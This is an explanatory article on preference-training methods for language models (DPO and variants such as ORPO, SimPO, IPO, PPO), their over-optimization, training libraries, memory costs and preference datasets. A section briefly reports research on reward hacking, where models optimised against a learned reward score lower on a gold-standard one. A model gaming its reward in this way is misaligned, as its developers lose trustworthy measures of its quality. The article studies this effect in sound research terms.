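DPO normally starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, so a team has two training runs to manage and needs a frozen copy of the model for the second. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the runs and needs no copy. Raheja and Pochhi write its loss as the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a preference term:

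$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the typical probability of a token in the answer (the geometric mean over all its tokens). The number λ sets the strength of the preference term. The SFT term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, which works against both answers becoming less likely.

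That is only an advantage if the chosen answer is good. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a model should imitate both answers if both are good and avoid both if both are bad, but a preference label doesn't show which case applies. On data like Meta's safety pairs for Llama 2-Chat, where both answers were often unsafe, ORPO would train a model to imitate the less harmful of two harmful answers.

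### Long answers

Preference datasets often favour longer answers, and DPO can exaggerate this bias. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how well answer length predicts a model's implicit reward. Length predicted the reward better in a 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones, and better when training held the model close to its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, learns the simplest pattern in the data.

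Simple preference optimization (SimPO) addresses length by averaging over tokens, and it also drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. Suppose a chosen answer has a log-probability of −50 over 100 tokens and a rejected one has −48 over 60. The rejected answer is more likely as a whole, mainly because it is shorter. Per token, the chosen answer averages −0.5 and the rejected one −0.8, so SimPO already scores the chosen answer higher.

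Without the reference model, a team needs less memory during training, or can skip computing the reference log-probabilities beforehand. But the loss then has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Answers from other models

IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO normally train on a fixed set of answers, which other models may have written. Xu and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They ran SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example answers, and then DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. An automatic evaluator judged only 55.4% of the resulting model's answers safe. A second round of SFT, on the safe answers in SafeRLHF, brought the model closer to the data, and DPO then reached 71.8%. When they also removed pairs whose two answers had the same safety label, the rate rose to 95.8%,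 but removing the pairs with two safe answers made the model much less helpful.

Iterative DPO replaces the fixed set of preference pairs with new ones in each round. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or another judge picks the better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then becomes the reference model for the next round. Xu and colleagues reported a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Online DPO does the same at much shorter intervals, so the model trains on answers it has just written.

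This brings back some of what DPO removed, because the model must generate text again and something must judge it. Only the value model is still unnecessary. Raheja and Pochhi describe hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), a less demanding compromise that applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and uses new answers only to estimate the divergence from the reference model. Nobody has to judge the new answers, since the divergence depends only on their probabilities.

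| Method | What it trains on | Separate SFT stage | Reference model | Writes new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Usually | Yes | No |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | No | No |
| SimPO | Pairs | Yes | No | No |
| Online or iterative DPO | Prompts, plus a judge or reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PPO | Prompts, plus a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

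### Too much training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking in RLHF by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels and then optimised answers against those models. Pushing the learned score too high eventually lowered the gold-standard score, an effect they called over-optimization.

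DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss stops decreasing once the margin is large enough. They used seven values of β and three sizes of the open model Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was small, which let the models move further, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

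The same curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]}$$

R is the quality of the answers, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. Quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the match isn't strong evidence that RLHF and DPO fail for the same reason.

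IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO or SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. The smallest models started to get worse almost immediately. Adding a length penalty to DPO didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so wordiness can't be the whole explanation.

A team can't tell from the usual training statistics when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the quality of a model's summaries and either its loss or its accuracy at picking the chosen answer. A falling probability for the chosen answers (likelihood displacement) wasn't a clear warning either, since it also happened while models were improving. So a team has to save the model at several points, generate answers from each version, and have a person or an automated judge evaluate them.

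### Guarantees against over-optimization

Theorists have tried to find out when DPO can avoid this. Viano and colleagues give a standard bound on how far DPO can fall short of the best policy, measured by the RLHF objective J. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\frac{R^2 e^{4R} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where N is the number of pairs, R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and c is a constant. The important term is $C_{\max}$, which measures how well the data cover the answers that a model might give. To find the coverage of a single policy, divide the probability it gives an answer by the probability that the source of the data gave it, and average this ratio over the policy's own answers. A policy that always gives an answer which the source wrote 1% of the time has a ratio of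 100. $C_{\max}$ is the worst such average for any policy that the model could represent, including absurd ones. For language models it could be enormous.

A better guarantee would depend only on how well the data covers the policy the team wants to match. Two methods from 2024 achieved this, one by changing the divergence penalty and the other by adding an SFT term to DPO. But both assume the team has the model that wrote the answers, or one whose answers are similar enough, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). This assumption often fails. For example, several models wrote the answers in the popular dataset UltraFeedback, including GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI doesn't release.

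Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, avoids this assumption. It divides the pairs into several parts and trains a separate small set of added weights on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. It then scores each answer by the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, apart from a correction that depends on the prompt. An answer that gets a high probability from only one model, perhaps because of an accident in that model's share of the data, therefore becomes unlikely. To write an answer, one model generates a candidate, and the program is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability.

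The proof for PEPO covers only a setting with a finite list of prompts and answers and a separate probability for each, which is far from a real language model. In experiments, PEPO also improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. However, a team has to run several sets of weights whenever the model generates text, and PEPO's exact version needs more attempts on prompts where the models disagree.

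### PPO against DPO in 2024

The original DPO paper reported better results than PPO, but mostly on small models and with PPO implementations that may have been poor. In April 2024, Xu and colleagues compared the methods again after working out how to tune PPO. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred their PPO model's answers 42% of the time and their DPO model's 30%; the rest were ties. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety (99.9% of its answers were safe, against 99.5% of PPO's), but the dataset's official reward model scored PPO's answers much higher for helpfulness.

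The gaps were much larger on programming problems. The reward came from running each program on test cases, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the results. The table shows results for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. On APPS, the figures are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten that passed the public tests.

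| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO can surpass other methods in every case. This is a bit too strong, since PPO did slightly worse than SFT on APPS with the smallest, 7-billion-parameter model. The DPO score of zero looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. They report that the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data, and its training pairs came from the dataset, not from the model itself.

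PPO's success depended heavily on tuning. A basic version with batches of 64 lowered the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes raised it to 44.4%: rescaling the estimates of how much better each token did than expected, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained. A team without experience in reinforcement learning could easily have gotten the 18.0% result.

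In June 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, an open assistant with 13 billion parameters, trained it using each method on the same pairs from five datasets, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

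PPO also had an average lead of 2.3 points on safety, but this came almost entirely from one dataset, conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models. The starting model scored 91.8 on safety. After training on these conversations, it scored 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. The DPO model scored slightly higher on three of the other four datasets, so the results don't show that PPO generally produces safer models.

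### Where the gap comes from

PPO differs from DPO in that it trains on new answers, has a separate reward model and uses a different loss. Iterative DPO adds the first two but keeps the DPO loss, which helps to separate their effects from that of the loss. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's dialogues, an independent reward model gave average scores of 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. Iterative DPO therefore closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss. The rest could come from the loss, or from iterative DPO refreshing its answers only between rounds.

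Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that gives a reason to expect new answers to help. Offline methods such as DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the answers of every possible policy. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only for the best policy, because it can try answers that aren't in the data and learn from their scores.

More recently, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with an online reinforcement learning method by training Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The online method was a version of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with the online method solved 58.0% of the test problems, and the one trained with DPO solved 49.1%. On the harder problems of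 the MATH benchmark, the same two models were almost equal, at 26.6% and 26.5%. The large gap on GSM8K may therefore have had more to do with learning the expected answer format than with mathematical ability. The online method also used a different loss, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure only the effect of learning from answers generated during training.

DPO trains no separate reward model, and Shi and colleagues explain that this makes its task harder. A reward model only has to judge a finished answer. A DPO model has to choose tokens one at a time, so it must also learn how good the answers are likely to be after each possible next token, which depends on how the reference model would continue. Even a simple reward can therefore lead to a complicated pattern of token probabilities. In their experiments with GPT-2-large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model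 learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce.

A bad reward model doesn't help, however. Online DPO did better than RLHF when Shi and colleagues trained only the last part of the reward model and left the language model unrestricted. It did worse than RLHF when they froze half of the language model and gave RLHF a perfect reward model. New answers don't fix the second case, because the half-frozen language model still can't represent the best policy.

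A better reward model may not improve the final assistant much. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used each to pick the best of 16 answers, the gain over the SFT model rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. But when they used each for PPO training, the assistant's average score rose only from 62.2 with the smaller reward model to 62.8 with the larger, mostly because of better results in maths.

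A reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, which is a clear advantage for a team with a particular goal. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with a large reward model on prompts from the GSM8K training set, test accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. If a program can check the answers, the team doesn't need a learned reward model, which is the idea behind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

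The strongest evidence against the DPO loss itself is the APPS experiment by Xu and colleagues. Iterative DPO did worse than SFT, even though its labels were nearly perfect and it trained mostly on the model's own programs. (For problems the model never solved, they took the chosen answer from the dataset.) Old data and a poor reward model therefore explain little of the failure. But Xu and colleagues spent far more effort on tuning PPO than on tuning DPO, so some of the difference may come from the settings.

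### The larger effect of data

Ivison and colleagues also found that the choice of data mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. On the five datasets they used for both methods, the DPO models' average scores ranged from 54.7 to 61.0. This 6.3-point difference is nine times the gain from using PPO instead of DPO. Across all 14 datasets they tried with DPO, the lowest average was 51.5, well below the model's score of 56.8 before preference training.

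Larger datasets did not reliably produce better models. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs led to almost the same average score as training on 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, and half a million pairs built from Reddit votes hardly improved the model. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which an AI model had rated each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

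More recent work has kept DPO fixed and improved the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that training on UltraMix, a selection from several open datasets, gave better results on a range of benchmarks than training on larger individual datasets. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked the prompts in UltraFeedback by how much preferences varied across pairs of answers. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, DPO can learn little from comparing them, and they prove that such prompts produce only small updates. Training on the 10% of prompts with the most variation gave better results than training on all of them. For a small team, selecting data this way costs less than switching to PPO.

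### Do any of the variants beat DPO?

Papers that propose a variant usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, datasets and tests. Li tried to make the comparison fair by running DPO and 19 variants five times each with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, data and code. On GSM8K, DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9% and SimPO lowest at 38.2%, while IPO scored 52.4% and KTO 50.5%. After a correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

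The variants may still differ. ORPO's four-point lead is substantial, but it failed the test because five runs per method are too few to confirm a difference of that size under such a strict threshold. Plain SFT also beat DPO in this setting, scoring 54.4% in separate runs, so ORPO may have done well because its loss includes SFT.

SimPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li set β to 0.1 and the target margin, γ, to 0.5. Because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, the chosen answer reaches that margin only when its typical token is about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. In practice, training would keep pushing the two answers apart almost without limit. The same β is reasonable for DPO because DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens.

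The ranking also changed with the size of the model. At 7 billion parameters, with the same β and γ, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, and SFT came last. Part of SimPO's lead came from formatting answers the way the test expected. An error in the code made supposedly separate runs identical, so these results amount to one run per method. A team that wants to use SimPO would have to test it on its own model, because results from a smaller one may not carry over.

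Li's experiments cover one family of models and one kind of task, but another paper gives their results some support. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO, KTO, ORPO and a fourth variant on writing Amazon reviews in the style of particular users. None of the variants was consistently better than DPO, and some were noticeably worse.

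The best recent evidence for a variant comes from Viano and colleagues, whose method RDPO uses ratings as well as preferences. RDPO subtracts a multiple of the difference in ratings between the chosen and rejected answers from the margin inside the DPO loss, so pairs with a larger difference need a larger margin. Averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on two benchmarks of general assistant tasks. But the other three methods didn't use the ratings, so RDPO's lead reflects the extra data as much as the change to the loss.

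## What do the open libraries supply, and what does a run need?

Most of these losses are available in free software. The best-known library is TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), from Hugging Face, a company that also runs the Hub, a website where people share models and datasets. TRL's DPO trainer offers 15 losses, and switching from DPO to IPO takes one setting. The library also handles the rest of training, from loading the model to dividing the work among several GPUs. The main limit for a small team is memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, DPO needs about half as much memory as PPO. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, cuts DPO's memory requirement to an eighth.

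### What a DPO trainer does

A user can start a run with one command:

```
trl dpo --model_name_or_path my-sft-model --dataset_name my-pairs --output_dir my-dpo-model
```

Each row of the dataset holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for this part of TRL, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". If a dataset names its columns differently, the user writes a short function to convert it. For chat data, the trainer adds the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The trainer doesn't check what the preferences are about, so the same command can train a model to refuse harmful requests or to carry them out.

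The trainer next turns the text into tokens and, by default, keeps only the first 1,024, counting the prompt and the answer together. This can cut off the end of a long answer, or the whole answer if the prompt alone reaches the limit. A team with long documents has to raise the limit, which takes more memory.

In each training step, the program takes eight pairs per GPU by default, which makes 16 texts. It runs the model on all of them and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, leaving out the prompt. It then does the same with the reference model. Together, these passes give the four log-probabilities that DPO needs for each pair. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows the calculation in about a dozen lines of code, for users who want to replace the loss with their own. Finally, the program computes the gradient of the loss and updates the model's parameters.

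Eight pairs is a small batch, and Rafailov and colleagues used 64. A team with one GPU can get the same effect through gradient accumulation, in which the program adds up the gradients from eight such batches before each update. This takes longer but needs hardly any extra memory.

TRL's default β of 0.1 and learning rate of one millionth match the settings that Rafailov and colleagues used for dialogue. The default of three passes through the data is more doubtful, since their later experiments with small values of β often gave the best results after a quarter of one pass. Every ten updates, the trainer records the loss, the implicit rewards and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. These figures can reveal a broken run, but they do not reliably measure answer quality. The trainer does not test on held-out pairs unless the user asks it to.

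### A run from start to finish

A typical run goes like this:

1. Choose a model that has been through SFT, or run SFT first, as a 2024 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* recommends.
2. Download or collect preference pairs, convert them to the three columns, and set some aside for testing.
3. Choose β, the learning rate and the number of passes. Try a few hundred pairs first to check that the model and the batch fit in memory.
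4. Train, saving the model at several points. TRL saves it every 500 updates by default.
5. Compare the saved versions' answers to the same set of new prompts.
6. Keep the best version. With LoRA, merge the added weights into the original ones or publish them as a small separate file.

The library automates the fourth step almost completely and helps with the second and sixth. The user still has to find good pairs and judge the results.

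### How much memory a 7-billion-parameter model takes

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual estimate comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which counts 16 bytes for each parameter being trained. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The common optimizer Adam also stores a more precise copy of the parameter and running averages of the gradient and its square, at 4 bytes each. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes because it needs no gradient or optimizer state.

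A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. The table applies these figures to PPO and DPO. Its values are calculated, not measured, and they leave out activations, the intermediate results that the program stores to compute gradients.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with four models of equal size | 224 GB (policy and value model) | 28 GB (reward and reference models) | 252 GB |
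| DPO | 112 GB | 14 GB (reference model) | 126 GB |
| DPO with reference scores computed beforehand | 112 GB | none | 112 GB |
| DPO with LoRA | about 0.7 GB | 14 GB (base model) | about 15 GB |

DPO saves memory mainly because it has no value model to train. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training saves another 14 GB, and TRL has a setting for this. PPO's four models don't have to be the same size, though. OpenAI's value and reward models for the largest InstructGPT were far smaller than its policy, and with a setup like that, DPO saves less memory than the table shows.

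The total also depends on how many bytes the program uses to store each number. *BAdam* (2024) assumes 4-byte gradients and so counts 18 bytes per trained parameter, which would bring ordinary DPO to 140 GB. TRL loads models at 4 bytes per parameter by default. This doubles the memory for frozen weights, so LoRA would need about 29 GB instead of 15. Changing this setting is a good first step for a user on a small budget.

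Activations can take as much memory as everything else put together. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, the weights, gradients and optimizer state of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 take 24 GB, and training on a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each needs roughly 60 GB more for activations. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when needed, reduces this to about 8 GB but adds a third to the computation. TRL turns checkpointing on by default.

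Full DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model needs 126 GB of memory, so it doesn't fit on a single 80 GB GPU. The simplest way to use several GPUs is to put a complete copy of everything on each one, give each GPU different preference pairs, and average the gradients. This speeds up training, but every GPU still needs the full 126 GB.

ZeRO, which Microsoft released as part of its DeepSpeed library, removes the duplication. If eight GPUs divide only the optimizer state among them, each holds 52.5 GB. If they also divide the gradients and the weights of both models, each holds just under 16 GB. With this full division, the GPUs exchange about 50% more data than in ordinary training, so it works best when the connections between them are fast. TRL can use DeepSpeed without changes to the user's training code.

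### Why LoRA needs no second copy

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the idea that fine-tuning changes a model in fairly simple ways. They freeze each weight matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Only A and B change during training. The rank r sets their size, and the constant α scales their effect. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

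The size of the adapter (all the added matrices together) is proportional to the rank. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a size of 700 million parameters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at rank 256, with matrices added to every layer, so rank 16 needs about 44 million. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take 0.7 GB, the figure in the table. Rank 256 would take about 11 GB and bring the total to 25 GB.

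LoRA suits DPO well because the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, which LoRA already keeps in memory. B begins as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at the start of training. The program can therefore run each batch with the adapter on to get the trained model's log-probabilities, then with it off to get the reference model's. *peft integration*, a copy of part of TRL's documentation, confirms that the trainer does this automatically. The second pass still takes time, but the program doesn't need to load a separate 14 GB model. The frozen weights must be those of the SFT model, so a team that also used LoRA for SFT should merge that adapter into the weights before starting DPO.

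The trained file is also small. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced it from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting two matrices in each layer. A team can therefore store dozens of variants of one model, or share an adapter with anyone who already has the base model.

LoRA works with PPO too. If the policy and the reference model share one frozen base, and the reward and value models share another, PPO would need about 30 GB by the same calculation. Memory alone therefore doesn't rule out PPO for a small team, but the team would still have to generate answers throughout training and tune an algorithm that is much more sensitive to its settings than DPO.

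### What 4-bit storage saves

With LoRA, frozen weights take up nearly all of the remaining memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores these weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. It divides them into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest value, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. To use a weight, the program converts it back to 16 bits. The adapter itself stays in 16 bits because training makes changes too small to represent in 4 bits.

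For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the 4-bit base took about 5 GB of memory and the adapter's weights 26 MB, so LoRA with 4-bit storage fits on many gaming GPUs, at least for short texts and small batches. Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional card.

Some researchers with modest hardware run DPO using LoRA without 4-bit storage. *OI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how easily misleading answer options influence language models, reports DPO training with 16-bit weights and rank-64 adapters on a single RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), LoRA made it possible to train OPT-350M, a very small model, on Google's Colab service. Even so, because of memory and GPU limits, the researchers ran DPO for one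 pass through the data instead of the two they would have preferred. By the calculation above, full DPO on a model of that size takes only about 6 GB before activations, so activations may have been the larger problem.

### Whether LoRA makes the model worse

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate separately in each case. LoRA performed as well as full training on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size. It did worse when a dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, and sometimes when batches were large.

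The learning rate and the choice of layers to adapt were especially important. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full training, and TRL's manual recommends a similar increase for DPO. The adapters also had to cover the model's feed-forward layers, because adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even when they had as many parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had likewise needed adapters on every linear layer to match full training. Yet one sample script in *peft integration* adapts only two attention matrices, so a beginner who copies it may get a worse model than LoRA can produce.

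Earlier comparisons were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several. In one, LoRA scored about two points lower on average across more than 100 tasks. In another, which tested carefully, it trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on the larger tasks. Poor settings probably explain part of this gap, but it's hard to say how much. Thinking Machines Lab measured SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO, so its results are only indirect evidence for preference training.

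The evidence for 4-bit storage is weaker for large models. Dettmers and colleagues present it as matching full 16-bit training, but *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that they did not establish this at 33 and 65 billion parameters. They considered full training infeasible at those sizes, so they had no baseline for comparison. A team that can't run full training either would otherwise have to use a smaller model, and a slightly imperfect large one may well be better.

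### TRL from 2020 to version 1.0

Leandro von Werra released the first version of TRL, a small library for reinforcement learning, in March 2020, more than three years before the DPO paper. The release history in von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026) lists four versions up to the end of 2022 and 22 in 2023. Kashif Rasul contributed the DPO trainer.

Version 1.0 of TRL came out at the end of March 2026. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library then had more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. It has a stable part, where updates shouldn't break existing programs without warning, and an experimental part, where anything may change. DPO was in the stable part, along with SFT, reward modelling and two reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and GRPO, while ORPO was in the experimental part. Hugging Face decides which methods to promote by weighing how many people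 use them against the work of maintaining them, so being in the stable part doesn't mean that a method trains models better.

The developers explain that post-training has changed too often for them to design the library around any one method. PPO made the reward model look essential, DPO made it optional, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then replaced it with a program that checks answers. They therefore keep each trainer largely separate, even if this means copying code. A user who wants to change DPO can edit its trainer without understanding the others.

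By version 1.11, in August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* library listed KTO among its main trainers and had added a trainer for on-policy distillation to its stable part.

### OpenRLHF and larger reinforcement learning runs

DPO needs little more than a program that trains one model. Reinforcement learning also needs fast text generation and a way to coordinate several models. OpenRLHF, an open library released in August 2023, was built to provide both. It combines three existing systems. Ray assigns the models to GPUs and schedules their work, vLLM generates the answers, and DeepSpeed handles the training.

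The design makes sense because generation takes most of a run's time. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took about 80% of the time in a PPO run with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A second paper of the same name (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at often more than 90% for models that write out long chains of reasoning. vLLM speeds up generation by wasting little of the memory it sets aside for each answer and by starting a new answer as soon as another finishes.

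A team with many GPUs can run each model on its own GPUs. A team with fewer can have the models take turns on the same ones, which OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* recommends for most work. Running generation and training at the same time is fastest, but the policy then learns partly from answers that an older version of it generated.

In the 2024 tests on 32 GPUs, OpenRLHF took about 75 minutes to run PPO on 1,024 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model, while DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier library, took 173 minutes. OpenRLHF could also run PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090 gaming cards, which have 96 GB between them. That is less than the 252 GB PPO would need, but 168 GB of that is optimizer state, which OpenRLHF can move to the computer's main memory. The remaining 84 GB would just fit on the cards, with little room for activations.

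OpenRLHF also has a DPO trainer, which can train a model with 34 billion parameters on eight 80 GB GPUs, according to the 2024 paper. But a team that only wants to run DPO on a small model gains little from the rest of the system. The sample PPO command in OpenRLHF's package description sets about 40 options, including the number of GPUs for each model and separate learning rates for the policy and the value model.

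### Choosing among the libraries

Unsloth and Axolotl use TRL's trainers, and LLaMA-Factory uses TRL for preference training. Unsloth replaces slow parts of the computation, and TRL's manual repeats the claim by Unsloth's developers that it trains up to twice as fast with up to 70% less memory. Axolotl lets users describe a run in a configuration file instead of writing code, and LLaMA-Factory runs from a single script. veRL is a separate system for large reinforcement learning runs, and its developers have tested it with a model of 671 billion parameters.

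| Library | What it builds on | What it suits | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face's Transformers library | SFT, DPO and moderate reinforcement learning | One GPU and a little Python |
| Unsloth | TRL | Faster training on one GPU | One GPU |
| Axolotl | TRL | Repeatable runs without custom code | A configuration file |
| LLaMA-Factory | TRL, for DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO | Standard methods with little set-up | One script |
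| OpenRLHF | Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed | Larger reinforcement learning runs | Usually several GPUs, and knowledge of Ray |
| veRL | Ray and a separate generation system | Very large reinforcement learning runs | The most set-up, and another library for DPO |

Much of this information comes from a comparison table in Hugging Face's announcement of TRL 1.0, so TRL's makers are rating their competitors. They acknowledge that some ratings are matters of judgement, and they rate TRL below several others for very large runs. The table also lists OpenRLHF as unable to train models that take images, but OpenRLHF added that feature the month after the announcement.

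OpenRLHF's developers have also published comparisons, which favour their own library. In the 2025 paper, one pass through the GSM8K maths problems with GRPO took OpenRLHF 28 minutes and TRL 86. The paper also reports average speed-ups over veRL of 1.22 to 1.68 times, depending on model size, but the timings printed beside those averages give only 1.15 to 1.39. OpenRLHF was still faster in every test, though by only 3% in one.

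Download figures are a poor measure of how many people use a library. A team that rents a new cloud machine for every run downloads TRL each time. Automated tests also download it, and so do people who install a library built on it. Three million downloads a month could therefore come from far fewer users. LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 stars on GitHub in March 2026, almost four times as many as TRL, but less than 1% of TRL's downloads. Some of its users probably copy the code directly from GitHub, which the download count doesn't include.

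A count of finished models is more informative. One of TRL's developers, posting as qgallouedec, said the Hub had more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. This count covers every method in the library, not only DPO, and presumably includes many experiments and abandoned projects. It leaves out private models, which Hugging Face believes account for most uses of TRL.

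## Where do the preference pairs come from, and what do they cost?

A DPO run also needs a file of preference pairs, which the libraries don't supply. When Meta built Llama 2-Chat, people judged every pair, at an estimated cost of several dollars each. Small teams now mostly use public datasets in which language models wrote the answers and another model judged them, for a few cents a pair. Newer methods don't need the judge or need only a fraction of the pairs. Nearly all of this data comes from a few large developers' models.

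### From crowdworkers to GPT-4

In 2022 Anthropic published about 170,000 dialogues, which Rafailov and colleagues later used to test DPO. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two answers. For a separate harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected answer. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) count 118,263 pairs in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, which leaves a little over a quarter of the dataset for harmlessness.

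Cui and colleagues, a group led from Tsinghua University, considered the existing public datasets too small or too narrow. OpenAI's largest had 92,858 pairs, all about summaries, and a general one from volunteers had only 17,966. Cui's group blamed the cost of human labour, so they had GPT-4 judge instead.

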